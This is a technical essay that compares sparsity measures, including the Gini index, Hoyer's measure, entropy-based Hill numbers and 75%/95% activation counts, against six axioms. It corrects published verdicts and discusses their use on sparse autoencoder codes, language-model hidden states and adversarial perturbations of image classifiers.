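Hurley and Rickard's proof of Rising Tide has an extra factor of $N$. The condition they reach holds even for vectors whose entries are all equal, but adding a constant to such a vector leaves the index at zero. Their conclusion is correct for all other vectors. Rickard's 2006 paper wrongly states that the index approaches 1 as one entry grows without limit. He also gives the score of $[0,0,0,0,1]$ as 0.8, which contradicts that statement because 0.8 is the highest score a vector of five entries can reach.

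### The dispute over Cloning

Pastor and colleagues report that the Gini index fails Cloning, and they label their proof a correction of Hurley and Rickard. But they use a different formula,

$$\frac{2}{N+1}\cdot\frac{\sum_k k\,c_{(k)}}{T} - 1,$$

which equals Hurley and Rickard's index multiplied by $N/(N+1)$. That factor grows with the length of the vector, so cloning raises the score. Each verdict is correct for the formula it was about.

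A third version divides the index by its maximum, $1 - 1/N$, so that every one-hot vector scores 1. This version also violates Cloning, as does any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and gives one-hot vectors of every length the same score.

| Version | $[0,1]$ | $[0,0,1,1]$ | $[0,1,3,5]$ | Joined to a copy of itself | One-hot, length $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurley and Rickard | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.472 | 0.472 | $1 - 1/N$ |
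| Pastor and colleagues | 1/3 | 2/5 | 0.378 | 0.420 | $(N-1)/(N+1)$ |
| Maximum rescaled to 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.630 | 0.540 | 1 |

All three versions rank vectors of equal length the same way, and their scores are nearly identical for long vectors. A vector of length $N$ with $k$ equal nonzero entries scores $1 - k/N$ in Hurley and Rickard's version, $1 - (k+1)/(N+1)$ in Pastor and colleagues' and $1 - (k-1)/(N-1)$ in the rescaled one. The version therefore matters when comparing short vectors of different lengths. From here on, "the Gini index" means Hurley and Rickard's version.

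### Hurley and Rickard's experiments

Hurley and Rickard also computed all fifteen measures on random vectors. In the Poisson experiment they used to support Cloning, only the Gini index, Hoyer's measure and kurtosis stabilized as the vector got longer. They rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 so that the curves would fit on one plot.

Among the other measures, the number of zeros and the number of entries below a threshold rose erratically, since a longer sample usually contains more of both. L1, the log and tanh measures, two of the entropy measures and a version of Lp with negative $p$ all fell almost linearly. These are sums with one term per entry, so they depend mostly on the vector's length.

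The Gini index converges to half the average absolute difference between two independent draws, divided by the mean. This is about 0.249 for a Poisson distribution with mean 5 and about 0.103 for one with mean 30, which matches Hurley and Rickard's expectation that Poisson distributions with smaller means are sparser.

A measure can satisfy Cloning without settling. Of the fifteen measures in Hurley and Rickard's table, only the Gini index and $u_\theta$ satisfy Cloning. $u_\theta$ compares the narrowest range containing a given share of the entries with the full range. It is not among the three that settled, probably because the full range depends on the smallest and largest entries, which tend to be more extreme in a larger sample.

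In the other experiment, the length stayed fixed and each entry was 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Sparsity should rise as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, and every measure rose except one based on Shannon entropy, although kurtosis rose mostly near $p = 1$. The Gini index of a vector of zeros and ones equals its share of zeros, so it rises linearly with $p$.

This is an easy test. All the active entries are equal, so the test can show whether a measure responds to the number of active entries, but not whether it responds to concentration among them. Even −L1 passes, because the L1 norm of a vector of zeros and ones is the number of ones.

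### Evidence from separating voices

Rickard tested whether sparsity measures could predict how well a computer can separate several people talking at once. One method splits the recording into short windows and measures the strength of each frequency in each window. If only one speaker is prominent at each time and frequency, the computer can recover each speaker by keeping the points where that speaker is prominent and deleting the rest. This works best when speakers rarely overlap, and sparse signals overlap less if they are active at independent times and frequencies.

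Rickard mixed two, three or four recordings of speech and varied the window length from 1 to 32,768 samples. He scored each separation by how much of the target speaker's energy it kept, minus how much of the other speakers' energy it let through. A window of 1,024 samples (64 milliseconds) had the best average score over more than 150 mixtures for each setting, whatever the number of speakers.

He then measured the sparsity of speech at the same window lengths with eleven measures, to see which of them also peaked at 1,024:

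| Measures | Window at which speech looked sparsest |
|---|---|
| Gini index (on squared entries), kurtosis | 1,024 samples |
| L0, L1, Lp with $p = 0.1$, tanh, log and four others | 2–4 samples or 4,096–16,384 samples |

Hurley and Rickard cite this result in favour of the Gini index, but it supports their version only indirectly. Rickard computed the index on squared entries, so it measured the concentration of energy, while their comparison uses the entries themselves. Kurtosis did as well as the Gini index. It fails Robin Hood in their table but, as the previous section explained, satisfies it when the transfers are of squared amounts. Both successful measures therefore satisfy Robin Hood and Scaling for energy.

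Seven of the nine unsuccessful measures lack Scaling, so their scores can also change just because a different window makes the coefficients larger or smaller. Rickard did not test Hoyer's ratio, but I expect it would also do well on squared entries.

### Recent uses on neural networks

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* studies how a language model's last hidden state (the vector that the final layer computes for the last token of the prompt) changes as the model's task gets harder. Raw activations are rarely exactly zero, so the paper measures concentration. It defines the Gini index as Hurley and Rickard do, but its main results use Hoyer's measure, effective rank (an entropy-based measure), and the share of energy in the largest 5% or 10% of entries.

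Harder tasks produced sparser vectors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five difficulty levels, the measures had absolute correlations with difficulty above 0.89 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors also became sparser when the researchers added wrong answer options, gave the model a context that contradicted what it had learned, or made the context longer.

The effect is much weaker for individual problems. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the correlation between difficulty and the energy share of the top 10% was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In an earlier layer of the 1.5B model, the correlation was slightly negative.

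One of the paper's additional measures is the average absolute activation, which lacks Scaling. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing a related sentence before the question with a random word lowered the L1 norm from about 5,067 to 3,689. This drop alone could mean only that the whole vector shrank, but the energy share of the top 5% also rose from 0.57 to 0.76, which uniform shrinking would not cause.

We cannot calculate the Gini index exactly from these results. The energy share of the top 10% gives the height of one point on the Lorenz curve of the squared entries, but the Gini index depends on the area under the whole curve. The curve can fall at one point and rise elsewhere.

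The Gini index has a more direct role in work on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, studied how the shape of the change depends on the norm used to limit its size. To avoid counting changes too small to see, they used the Gini index and Hoyer's measure, citing Hurley and Rickard's criteria. Hoyer's measure does not satisfy Cloning, but this was not a problem because images in a dataset have a fixed size.

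Duhme and colleagues attacked nine image classifiers on four datasets, varying $p$ from 1 to 2. For each $p$, they set the size limit so that the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to a third of its normal level. Because the limits differed between norms, a measure without Scaling would have reflected the size of a change as well as its sparsity. Values of $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best trade-off between sparse and smooth changes, although the best value depended on the classifier and the dataset. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 before averaging the curves, so the averages show where sparsity is relatively high, but not how much it changes in absolute terms.

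### Practical costs

Computing the Gini index requires sorting, which takes on the order of $N \log N$ steps, while the sums in L1 or Hoyer's measure take on the order of $N$. For sparse codes, sorting adds little computation because the zeros all go first and only the active entries need sorting.

In $[1,2,100,101]$, moving 0.5 from the 2 to the 1 lowers the Gini index by exactly as much as moving 0.5 from the 100 to the 2, because both transfers are between neighbouring ranks and the size of the gap doesn't affect the result. Hoyer's measure falls far more with the second transfer, which lowers the sum of squares by 97.5, compared with 0.5 for the first.

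Because the index depends on rank, it is also awkward to use as a training objective. Its slope jumps whenever two entries swap places in rank, and it has no single slope where entries are tied, as the zeros in a sparse code are. Pastor and colleagues mention earlier work that maximised the Gini index to reconstruct sparse signals from a small number of measurements. Maximising the index did slightly better than minimising L1, but the algorithm tended to be unstable.

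For scoring SAE codes, the main difficulty is that very sparse vectors all score close to 1. A vector with $k$ equal nonzero entries scores $1 - k/N$, so with 1,000 entries, going from 20 active entries to 10 raises the index only from 0.98 to 0.99. More generally, if $G_{\text{active}}$ is the Gini index of the nonzero entries alone, then

$$1 - G = \frac{k}{N}\,\big(1 - G_{\text{active}}\big).$$

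When 5% of the entries are active, the index must lie between 0.95 and 1, however the activation is distributed among them.

Pastor and colleagues count the Gini index among the measures that are better at distinguishing highly sparse vectors. They base this on vectors of 1,000 entries whose sizes fall off as a power of their rank. The index does separate the less extreme of these vectors well, but not the sparsest:

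| Size of the $i$-th largest entry | Share of the total in the largest entry | Gini index | $N(1 - G)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/i$ | 13% | 0.734 | 266 |
| $1/i^2$ | 61% | 0.992 | 8.1 |
| $1/i^3$ | 83% | 0.998 | 1.7 |

The last column multiplies $1-G$ by the vector's length $N$, which makes the differences visible again. For $k$ equal nonzero entries, $N(1-G)$ is $k$, so it works as a count of active entries that gives less weight to weak ones. However, it no longer satisfies Cloning, because joining a vector to a copy of itself doubles $N(1-G)$. Appending a zero leaves it unchanged.

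## Entropy-based counts

The Gini index gives one weighted count of active entries, $N(1-G)$, which is 2.11 for $[0,1,3,5]$. Entropy gives a family of such counts, with L0 at one end. Most of them satisfy Robin Hood, Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates. Hurley and Rickard missed this because they gave Shannon entropy the wrong sign and concluded that it satisfies none of the six properties.

### From shares to a count

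Dividing each entry of a vector by the total gives shares $p_j = c_j / \sum_i c_i$, which add up to 1. The shares of $[0,1,3,5]$ are 0, 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9.

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 to measure how unpredictable a message is. For a list of shares it is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing. Suppose we pick one unit of activation at random and ask which entry it came from. If a single entry holds everything, the answer is certain and $H$ is 0. If $k$ entries have equal shares, there are $k$ equally likely answers and $H = \ln k$, which is the most that $k$ nonzero entries can reach.

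The exponential $e^H$ is therefore $k$ for $k$ equal entries and less than $k$ for unequal ones, which makes it an effective count. For $[0,1,3,5]$, $H$ is 0.937 and $e^H$ is 2.55, so the vector has the same entropy as one with 2.55 equal entries. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter as long as the exponential uses the same base. In bits the entropy is 1.35, and $2^{1.35}$ is also 2.55.

We can get the same number by averaging. An entry with share $p$ would need $1/p$ entries of its size to make up the whole total. In $[0,1,3,5]$ this is 9 for the 1, 3 for the 3 and 1.8 for the 5. If we average these three numbers and weight each by its entry's share, the result depends on the kind of average:

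- The arithmetic mean is 3, which is L0.
- The geometric mean is 2.55, which is $e^H$.
- The harmonic mean is 2.31, which is $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, or $(L_1/L_2)^2$.

Ecologists call the last of these the inverse Simpson index, and economists use its reciprocal, the Herfindahl index, to measure how concentrated an industry is. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI used $(L_1/L_2)^2$ to measure how widely a single latent affects a language model's output. Expressed as a percentage, it was 10–14% for SAE latents and about 60% for individual entries of the model's activation vector.

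### The Hill numbers

In 1961 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi extended Shannon's entropy to a family with one parameter, the order $q$. In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill proposed measuring biodiversity by the exponentials of Rényi's entropies, with $p_j$ as the share of animals or plants that belong to species $j$. These counts are now called Hill numbers:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_{p_j > 0} p_j^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

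At $q = 0$ every nonzero share contributes 1, so $D_0$ is L0. The formula is undefined at $q = 1$, but its limit there is $e^H$. As $q$ grows without bound, $D_q$ approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

| Order | $[0,1,3,5]$ | After the transfer to $[0,2,3,4]$ | Joined to a copy of itself | $u = [97,1,1,1]$ | $v = [50,50,0,0]$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (L0) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2.74 | 2.94 | 5.48 | 1.65 | 2 |
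| 1 (Shannon) | 2.55 | 2.89 | 5.10 | 1.18 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 2.79 | 4.63 | 1.06 | 2 |
| $\infty$ | 1.80 | 2.25 | 3.60 | 1.03 | 2 |

A higher count means a less sparse vector, so the sparsity measure is $-D_q$. It satisfies Scaling because rescaling the vector doesn't change the shares. As with the Lp measures, a Robin Hood transfer raises the sum of $p_j^q$ if $q$ is below 1 and lowers it if $q$ is above 1. The outer exponent $1/(1-q)$ is positive in the first case and negative in the second, so the count goes up in both. The count also goes up at $q = 1$, since $-p \ln p$ is concave.

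For the count $D_q$, Robin Hood holds strictly at every order $q$ except 0 and infinity, and Rising Tide and Bill Gates follow. Babies holds only weakly, because an added zero has no share of the total and so doesn't change the count. Cloning fails. L2/L1 has the same properties, because $D_2$ is its inverse square. For other orders, $D_q$ is a power of $L_q/L_1$. Pastor and colleagues noticed this and treated Rényi's entropies and Hoyer's measure as two uses of the same ratio of norms.

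When the Lorenz curves of two vectors cross, which one is sparser depends on the order. Here $v$ is sparser than $u$ at orders below about 0.36 and less sparse at orders above it. As with the pq-mean, a score therefore means little without its order.

### Replication and Cloning

Entropy and its exponential rank vectors in the same order, but the exponential is easier to interpret. If the number of equally active latents falls from 100 to 50, the exponential also falls from 100 to 50, while the entropy falls by only 15%, from 4.61 to 3.91.

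Ecologists formally require diversity measures to satisfy the replication principle. If two islands have the same number of animals and the same list of shares, but no species in common, pooling them must double the diversity. All Hill numbers satisfy this principle. Pooling splits each share $p$ into two shares of $p/2$, which multiplies the sum of $p^q$ by $2^{1-q}$, and the outer exponent turns that factor into 2. Shannon entropy violates the principle because pooling only adds $\ln 2$. For $[0,1,3,5]$, this raises the entropy from 0.937 to 1.630.

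Cloning applies to the same operation as replication but requires the score to stay the same. Dalton wanted to know how unequal people's incomes are, and adding an identical population doesn't change that. Ecologists, however, want to know how many species there are. The latents in an SAE code correspond to species, so replication suits a person who has to inspect every active latent. Dividing a Hill number by the length of the vector gives a measure that satisfies Cloning instead.

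Pastor and colleagues nevertheless report that Shannon's and Rényi's entropies satisfy their version of Cloning. They explain that for entropy, replication means more observations of the same process, with no new possible outcomes. For example, pooling two islands that have the same species in the same proportions changes neither the shares nor the number of species. But their formula for the axiom joins the list of probabilities to copies of itself, which raises the entropy once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

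The paper also reports that both entropies satisfy the strict form of Babies, in which adding a zero must lower the entropy. But a lemma in the same paper proves that adding an outcome with probability zero leaves its general entropy function unchanged. The reported results are consistent with the lemma only if "adding a zero" means making one of the existing outcomes impossible.

### The errors in Hurley and Rickard's table

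Hurley and Rickard took three entropy measures from earlier work by Kreutz-Delgado and Rao. They list the two based on Shannon's formula as

$$H_S = -\sum_j s_j \log s_j^2, \quad s_j = \frac{c_j^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_S' = -\sum_j c_j \log c_j^2.$$

Since $\log s^2$ is $2 \log s$, $H_S$ is twice the Shannon entropy of the squared entries' shares. $H_S'$ uses the entries without turning them into shares.

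According to its title, the table lists measures that increase with sparsity, but entropy increases with evenness. Hurley and Rickard even describe these formulas as measures of diversity. I suspect the minus sign in Shannon's definition misled them. That sign makes the entropy positive, and a sparsity measure needs a second minus sign.

The next table gives the values of $H_S$ on Hurley and Rickard's test vectors, using natural logarithms and a complete copy of the vector for Cloning. According to Hurley and Rickard, $H_S$ fails every property in the table.

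| Property | Vectors compared | $H_S$ as listed | Verdict on $-H_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | $[0,1,3,5]$ and $[0,2,3,4]$ | 1.38, 1.93 | correct here, fails elsewhere |
| Scaling | $[0,1,3,5]$ and $[0,2,6,10]$ | 1.38, 1.38 | holds |
| Rising Tide | $[0.1,0.3,0.5]$ and $[0.15,0.35,0.55]$ | 1.38, 1.54 | holds |
| Cloning | $[0,1,3,5]$ and two copies of it | 1.38, 2.77 | fails |
| Bill Gates | $[0,1,3,5]$ and $[0,1,3,20]$ | 1.38, 0.25 | holds |
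| Babies | $[0,1,3,5]$ and $[0,0,0,1,3,5]$ | 1.38, 1.38 | weak only |

The entropy measure satisfies Scaling with either sign, so the verdict that it fails is wrong. Doubling a vector multiplies every squared entry and their total by four, so each entry's share of the total stays the same. The two vectors in the supposed counterexample therefore have equal scores.

Reversing the sign of the entropy makes it satisfy Rising Tide and Bill Gates. Adding a constant to every entry (Rising Tide) raises small entries by a larger factor than large ones, which makes the squared shares more even and raises the entropy. Increasing the largest entry (Bill Gates) takes share from all the others, which lowers the entropy.

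$-H_S'$ also does better than the table suggests. It satisfies Bill Gates, and it satisfies Robin Hood strictly because $c \log c$ is convex. It does fail Scaling and Cloning, and it satisfies Babies only weakly. Whether it satisfies Rising Tide depends on the units. The score falls between the two small vectors in the table, as the property requires, but rises if we multiply both vectors by ten.

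Hurley and Rickard observed two effects of the sign error. They thought it odd that both Shannon measures give the highest score to entries at some nonzero value below 1. The function $-c \log c^2$ peaks at about 0.37, and with the correct sign an entry of that size contributes the least to sparsity instead of the most. They also found that $H_S$ did not rise in their experiment with random zeros and ones. For such vectors $H_S$ is twice the logarithm of the number of ones, so it falls as that number falls. $H_S'$ can't have risen either, since it is 0 for every vector of zeros and ones, but they don't mention this.

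The third entropy measure, the Gaussian entropy $-\sum_j \log c_j^2$, has the right sign, and "Comparing Measures of Sparsity" lists it as satisfying Robin Hood and Rising Tide. Both proofs need every entry to be positive, because one zero makes the score infinite. Leaving out the zeros, as the paper does for Lp with negative $p$, would break Robin Hood, since the transfer from $[0,4]$ to $[1,3]$ would raise the score from −2.77 to −2.20 instead of lowering it. The measure is therefore of no use for SAE codes, which are mostly zeros.

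### Magnitudes or squared magnitudes

$H_S$ fails Robin Hood even with the correct sign because, like kurtosis, it uses squared entries. In $[1,3,10]$, moving one unit from the 3 to the 1 gives the more even $[2,2,10]$ but raises the 10's share of the squared total from 90.9% to 92.6%.

| Shannon count | $[1,3,10]$ | $[2,2,10]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of magnitude | 2.14 | 2.22 |
| Shares of squared magnitude | 1.40 | 1.37 |

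The count is higher for the more even vector when it is computed from shares of magnitude, as the Robin Hood property requires. It is lower when computed from shares of squared magnitude, which makes the more even vector appear sparser. Kurtosis is 1 divided by the order-2 count computed from shares of squared magnitude.

Orders above 0 and up to 1/2 don't have this problem. The order-$q$ count of the squared shares is a power of $L_{2q}/L_2$. Diao and colleagues showed that a ratio of norms can fail Robin Hood if both exponents are above 1, which happens here for any $q$ above 1/2, including Shannon's order, 1. At exactly 1/2 the count is $(L_1/L_2)^2$, which equals the order-2 count of the plain shares.

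Each squared share is approximately one latent's fraction of the reconstruction's squared length, or energy, leaving out the decoder's constant term. If the active latents' directions were perpendicular and had length 1, the squared activations would add up to that squared length and the fractions would be exact. They are only approximate because SAE directions overlap. I would use plain magnitudes unless the question is about energy, and in either case I would state which shares went into the count.

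### Counting up to 75% or 95% of the activation

Zhang and Wang define a simpler count for SAE codes. They sort the activations on each token from largest to smallest, count how many it takes to reach 75% or 95% of the total, and average that count over tokens.

They score sparsity because people have to be able to use the explanations. Even if every latent had one clear meaning, nobody could follow an explanation that listed a thousand of them. L0 can exaggerate this problem when many activations are tiny but not zero. They give TopK SAEs as an example, because TopK training doesn't explicitly penalise negligible activations. Their ordinary count of active latents ignores activations below about 0.00001, but a count with a fixed cutoff doesn't satisfy Scaling.

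The counts are part of a larger evaluation of more than 600 SAEs across seven designs, mostly on small open language models. Zhang and Wang trained 162 of these SAEs themselves. Besides sparsity, they score how well each SAE reconstructs activations, how many latents are dead, how many are duplicates, and whether each latent has a single meaning.

The analysis of concentration uses a 90% version of the count and compares it with dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on a token. The ten latents that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activation on an average token in the median SAE, and over 30% in some. For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty or p-annealing on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this share rose with sparsity, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.99. For TopK SAEs, the correlation was above 0.8 on Pythia but slightly negative on Gemma.

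I don't find the positive correlation surprising, though Zhang and Wang call it counterintuitive because they expected sparser codes to spread activation more evenly. When $k$ latents are active, their average share is $1/k$, which grows as $k$ shrinks. The 90% count and dominance are also computed from the same shares, so some of the correlation follows from how they are defined.

They also apply the idea to whole dictionaries by adding up each latent's activation over the data. In the median SAE, 3.3% of the latents supply half of all activation, 11.8% supply 75%, and 26.6% supply 90%. For a dictionary with 16,384 latents, 11.8% is about 1,900. These figures are a poor guide to how activation is distributed on individual tokens. If each of four tokens activates a single, different latent with equal strength, one latent supplies all the activation on each token, but three are needed to supply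 75% over the whole text.

A low count per token doesn't guarantee that the few latents left to read are the clearest. Zhang and Wang had one language model write a short explanation of each latent, then had a model use the explanation to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. Guessing would give the correct ranking about 17% of the time. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but the dominant latents scored lower in 65% of the SAEs.

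### Testing the 75% and 95% counts

The 75% and 95% counts depend only on shares, so they satisfy Scaling. A Robin Hood transfer never increases the combined share of the $k$ largest entries, so it can't lower either count, but it often leaves both unchanged. Robin Hood therefore holds only weakly:

| Vector | 75% count | 95% count |
|---|---|---|
| $[0,1,3,5]$ | 2 | 3 |
| After the transfer to $[0,2,3,4]$ | 2 | 3 |
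| Scaled to $[0,2,6,10]$ | 2 | 3 |
| With one entry raised, $[0,1,3,20]$ | 1 | 2 |
| Joined to a copy of itself | 4 | 6 |
| With a zero appended | 2 | 3 |

The 75% count also satisfies Rising Tide, Bill Gates and Babies only weakly. For example, raising the largest entry lowers the count until that entry holds 75% of the total, and after that the count stays at 1. The 75% count does not satisfy Cloning. L0, as used with SAEs, gets the same result on each property.

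These counts don't quite satisfy the replication principle either, because they have to be whole numbers. Three equal latents have a 75% count of 3, but six have a count of 5 rather than 6. They also aren't effective counts in the strict sense, since a code with 40 equal activations has a 75% count of 30 and a 95% count of 38, rather than 40.

The 75% and 95% counts improve on L0 for TopK SAEs. For a code with 50 active latents, the 75% count is 38 if the activations are equal, but 1 if one latent has an activation of 951 and the other 49 have activations of 1.

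How much weak activations affect such a count depends on the percentage. If we add 1,000 latents with activations of 0.001 each to a code with activations of 5, 3 and 1, the new latents make up 10% of the total activation.

| Count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 1,003 |
| 95% count | 3 | 503 |
| Shannon count | 2.55 | 6.42 |
| Order-2 count | 2.31 | 2.86 |
| 75% count | 2 | 2 |

The 95% count includes 500 of the tiny activations to get from 90% to 95% of the total, while the 75% count includes none. But the 75% count can still miss large differences between codes. In the earlier pair, the first code has one latent at 61 and 39 at 1, and the second has 20 latents at 5, yet both have a 75% count of 15. The 95% count ranks the second code as sparser, with 19 against 35 for the first. The Shannon and order-2 counts rank the first as sparser. They are 8.1 and 2.7 for the first code,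 and both are 20 for the second.

The 75% count is easy to understand because it is the number of latents a person must read to cover three quarters of the activation. I would still rather use the Shannon or order-2 count to compare SAEs, because both respond to every Robin Hood transfer and neither jumps when a latent's share crosses a cutoff. For example, the 75% count is 1 for $[751, 249]$ and 2 for $[749, 251]$, while the order-2 count is 1.60 for both.

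## Counts, fractions and the full table of verdicts

Published verdicts on the same measure sometimes conflict because papers use different formulas or treat ties differently. The table below uses one standard throughout and lists Hurley and Rickard's fifteen measures first, then seven others.

"Yes" means strict satisfaction (or, for Scaling and Cloning, an unchanged score), and "weak" means that only the weak form holds. The earlier exceptions for equal entries and one-hot vectors still apply. An asterisk marks a verdict that differs from Hurley and Rickard's when we count weak satisfaction as failure, as they did.

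| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of zeros | weak | yes | weak | no | weak | yes |
| Number of entries up to $\epsilon$ | no | no | weak | no | weak | yes |
| −L1 | weak | no | yes | no | no | weak |
| −Lp, $0<p<1$ | yes | no | yes | no | no | weak |
| L2/L1 | yes | yes | yes* | no | yes | weak |
| −tanh | only if $b \le 1$* | no | yes | no | no | weak |
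| −log | no | no | yes | no | no | weak |
| Kurtosis | no | yes | yes | no | yes | weak |
| $u_\theta$ | no | yes | weak | yes | weak* | no |
| −Lp, $p<0$ | no | no | no | no | yes | weak |
| Gaussian entropy | weak* | no | yes | no | no | weak |
| $-H_S$ (sign corrected) | no | yes* | yes* | no | yes* | weak |
| $-H_S'$ (sign corrected) | yes* | no | no | no | yes* | weak |
| Hoyer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | weak* |
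| Gini index | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Not in the 2008 table** | | | | | | |
| −L0, counting nonzeros | weak | yes | weak | no | weak | weak |
| −L0$/N$ | weak | yes | weak | yes | weak | yes |
| $-D_q$, $0<q<\infty$ | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | weak |
| $-D_q/N$, $0<q<\infty$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $-D_\infty/N$ | weak | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $-N(1-G)$ | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | weak |
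| pq-mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Ten of the ninety published verdicts change, but the Gini index is still the only one of the original fifteen measures with all six properties. The sections on the individual measures explain the changes for every measure except $u_\theta$, which is 1 minus the narrowest range containing a share $\theta$ of the entries, divided by the full range. Hurley and Rickard's proof that $u_\theta$ has the Bill Gates property assumes that the narrowest range is greater than zero. With $\theta = 1/2$, the two zeros in $[0,0,1,5]$ already make up half the entries and have a range of zero, so the score stays at 1 however large the 5 becomes.

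Kurtosis and $-H_S$ satisfy Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates but not Robin Hood. Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Rising Tide and Bill Gates, but the converse is false, so a measure that satisfies the latter two may still give a more even vector a higher sparsity score.

### Effective counts

L0, the Shannon count $e^H$, the order-2 count $(L_1/L_2)^2$ and $N(1-G)$ have different formulas but behave alike. Each equals $k$ for a vector with $k$ equal nonzero entries. Joining a vector to a copy of itself doubles all four, and appending zeros changes none of them. They differ in how much they discount weak entries, and L0 does not discount them at all.

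It is not obvious that the Gini index should contain a count. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, write the index with the entries in descending order, so that the largest has rank 1. If $c_r$ is the entry with rank $r$ and $T$ is the total,

$$G = \frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{r=1}^{N}(N + 1 - 2r)\,c_r = \frac{N+1}{N} - \frac{2R}{N}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{N} r\,c_r.$$

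$R$ is the mean rank, weighted by activation. If we pick one unit of activation at random, $R$ is the average position in the sorted list of the entry it came from. Rearranging gives

$$N(1 - G) = 2R - 1.$$

For $[0,1,3,5]$, $R$ is $(1\cdot5 + 2\cdot3 + 3\cdot1)/9 = 1.56$ and the count is 2.11. With $k$ equal entries the mean rank is $(k+1)/2$, so the count is $k$. Zeros come last in the list and have no weight, so adding more of them doesn't affect $R$.

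The Shannon count has a different interpretation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Effective Number of Nonzeros*, prove that it equals L0 multiplied by an efficiency factor:

$$e^{H} = L_0 \times e^{-D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual shares are from equal shares among the nonzero entries. If those entries are equal, the divergence is zero and the factor is 1. For $[0,1,3,5]$ the factor is 0.85, which reduces the count from 3 to 2.55.

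He and colleagues recommend this count for noisy signals and describe it as immune to long tails of tiny values. Their own formula for adding a tail implies a more limited claim. If $n$ equal tiny entries hold a share $\delta$ of the total, the new count is

$$e^{h(\delta)} \cdot K^{1-\delta} \cdot n^{\delta},$$

where $K$ is the count without the tail and $h(\delta) = -\delta\ln\delta - (1-\delta)\ln(1-\delta)$. In the earlier example of 1,000 tiny entries added to $[5,3,1]$, the tail held 10% of the total and raised the count from 2.55 to 6.42. A tail with 1% of the total raises it only to 2.87. The Shannon count is therefore far more robust than L0, but it isn't immune.

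In *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, Lopes (2015) proposed the whole Hill family as a measure of sparsity, partly to explain where the various ratios of norms come from. He shows that the count never rises as the order $q$ increases, so every member is a lower bound on L0. $N(1-G)$ has no fixed place in this sequence. It is below the order-2 count for $[0,1,3,5]$ (2.11 against 2.31) but above it for 1,000 entries that fall off as $1/i^2$ (8.1 against 2.5).

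There is still an upper limit. Sheng and colleagues prove that the pq-mean with $p=1$ and $q=2$ never exceeds the Gini index. Both counts ignore zeros, so we can drop the zeros before applying this result, which gives

$$N(1-G) \le \sqrt{L_0 \cdot D_2}.$$

### Dividing by the length

An effective count $K$ fails Cloning because copying the vector doubles $K$. Copying also doubles the length $N$, so $K/N$ stays the same and satisfies Cloning. Appending a zero doesn't change $K$ but raises $N$ by 1, so $K/N$ falls and the sparsity score $-K/N$ rises, as Babies requires. The other four properties compare vectors of equal length, so dividing by $N$ doesn't change whether they hold.

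The Gini index is 1 minus a fraction of this form, $G = 1 - K/N$, where $K = N(1-G)$. The pq-mean with $p=1$ and $q=2$ is $1 - \sqrt{D_2/N}$. Even L1 gains the two properties when we divide it by $N$, which is why Pastor and colleagues list it as satisfying Cloning and call this a correction of Hurley and Rickard. The divided L1 still lacks Scaling and strict Robin Hood.

Pastor and colleagues call the two forms absolute and relative. In their example, $[1,0]$ and $[1,1,0,0]$ both need half of their entries for an exact representation, and the absolute counts are 1 and 2.

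No measure with strict Robin Hood and Scaling can both satisfy Cloning and ignore appended zeros, because Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply strict Babies, which requires the score to rise when a zero is appended. We therefore have to decide whether the length of the vector should matter. Hoyer's measure has neither property, since its score changes when we copy a vector and, except for one-hot vectors, when we append a zero.

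Lopes's subject, compressed sensing, needs the count. Its aim is to recover a long signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has entries. If the signal has $k$ nonzero entries and length $N$, about $k \log N$ random measurements are enough. Joining a signal to a copy of itself roughly doubles the number of measurements required, and a score that satisfies Cloning would not reflect this. Lopes also proves that for a standard recovery method, the relative error with $n$ measurements grows as

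$$\sqrt{\frac{D_2 \log(eN/n)}{n}},$$

so the order-2 count helps determine how well the method works even when no entry is exactly zero.

The fraction suits questions about a distribution, such as whether income is more concentrated in one country than in another with ten times the population.

### The claim that only the Gini index qualifies

Hurley and Rickard claimed in their 2008 preprint that only the Gini index has all six properties. The journal version of October 2009 omits this claim and adds the pq-mean, which the anonymous reviewers had suggested, according to Pastor and colleagues. Diao and colleagues trace a version of the pq-mean with $q = 2$ to a 2005 paper by Bronstein and others.

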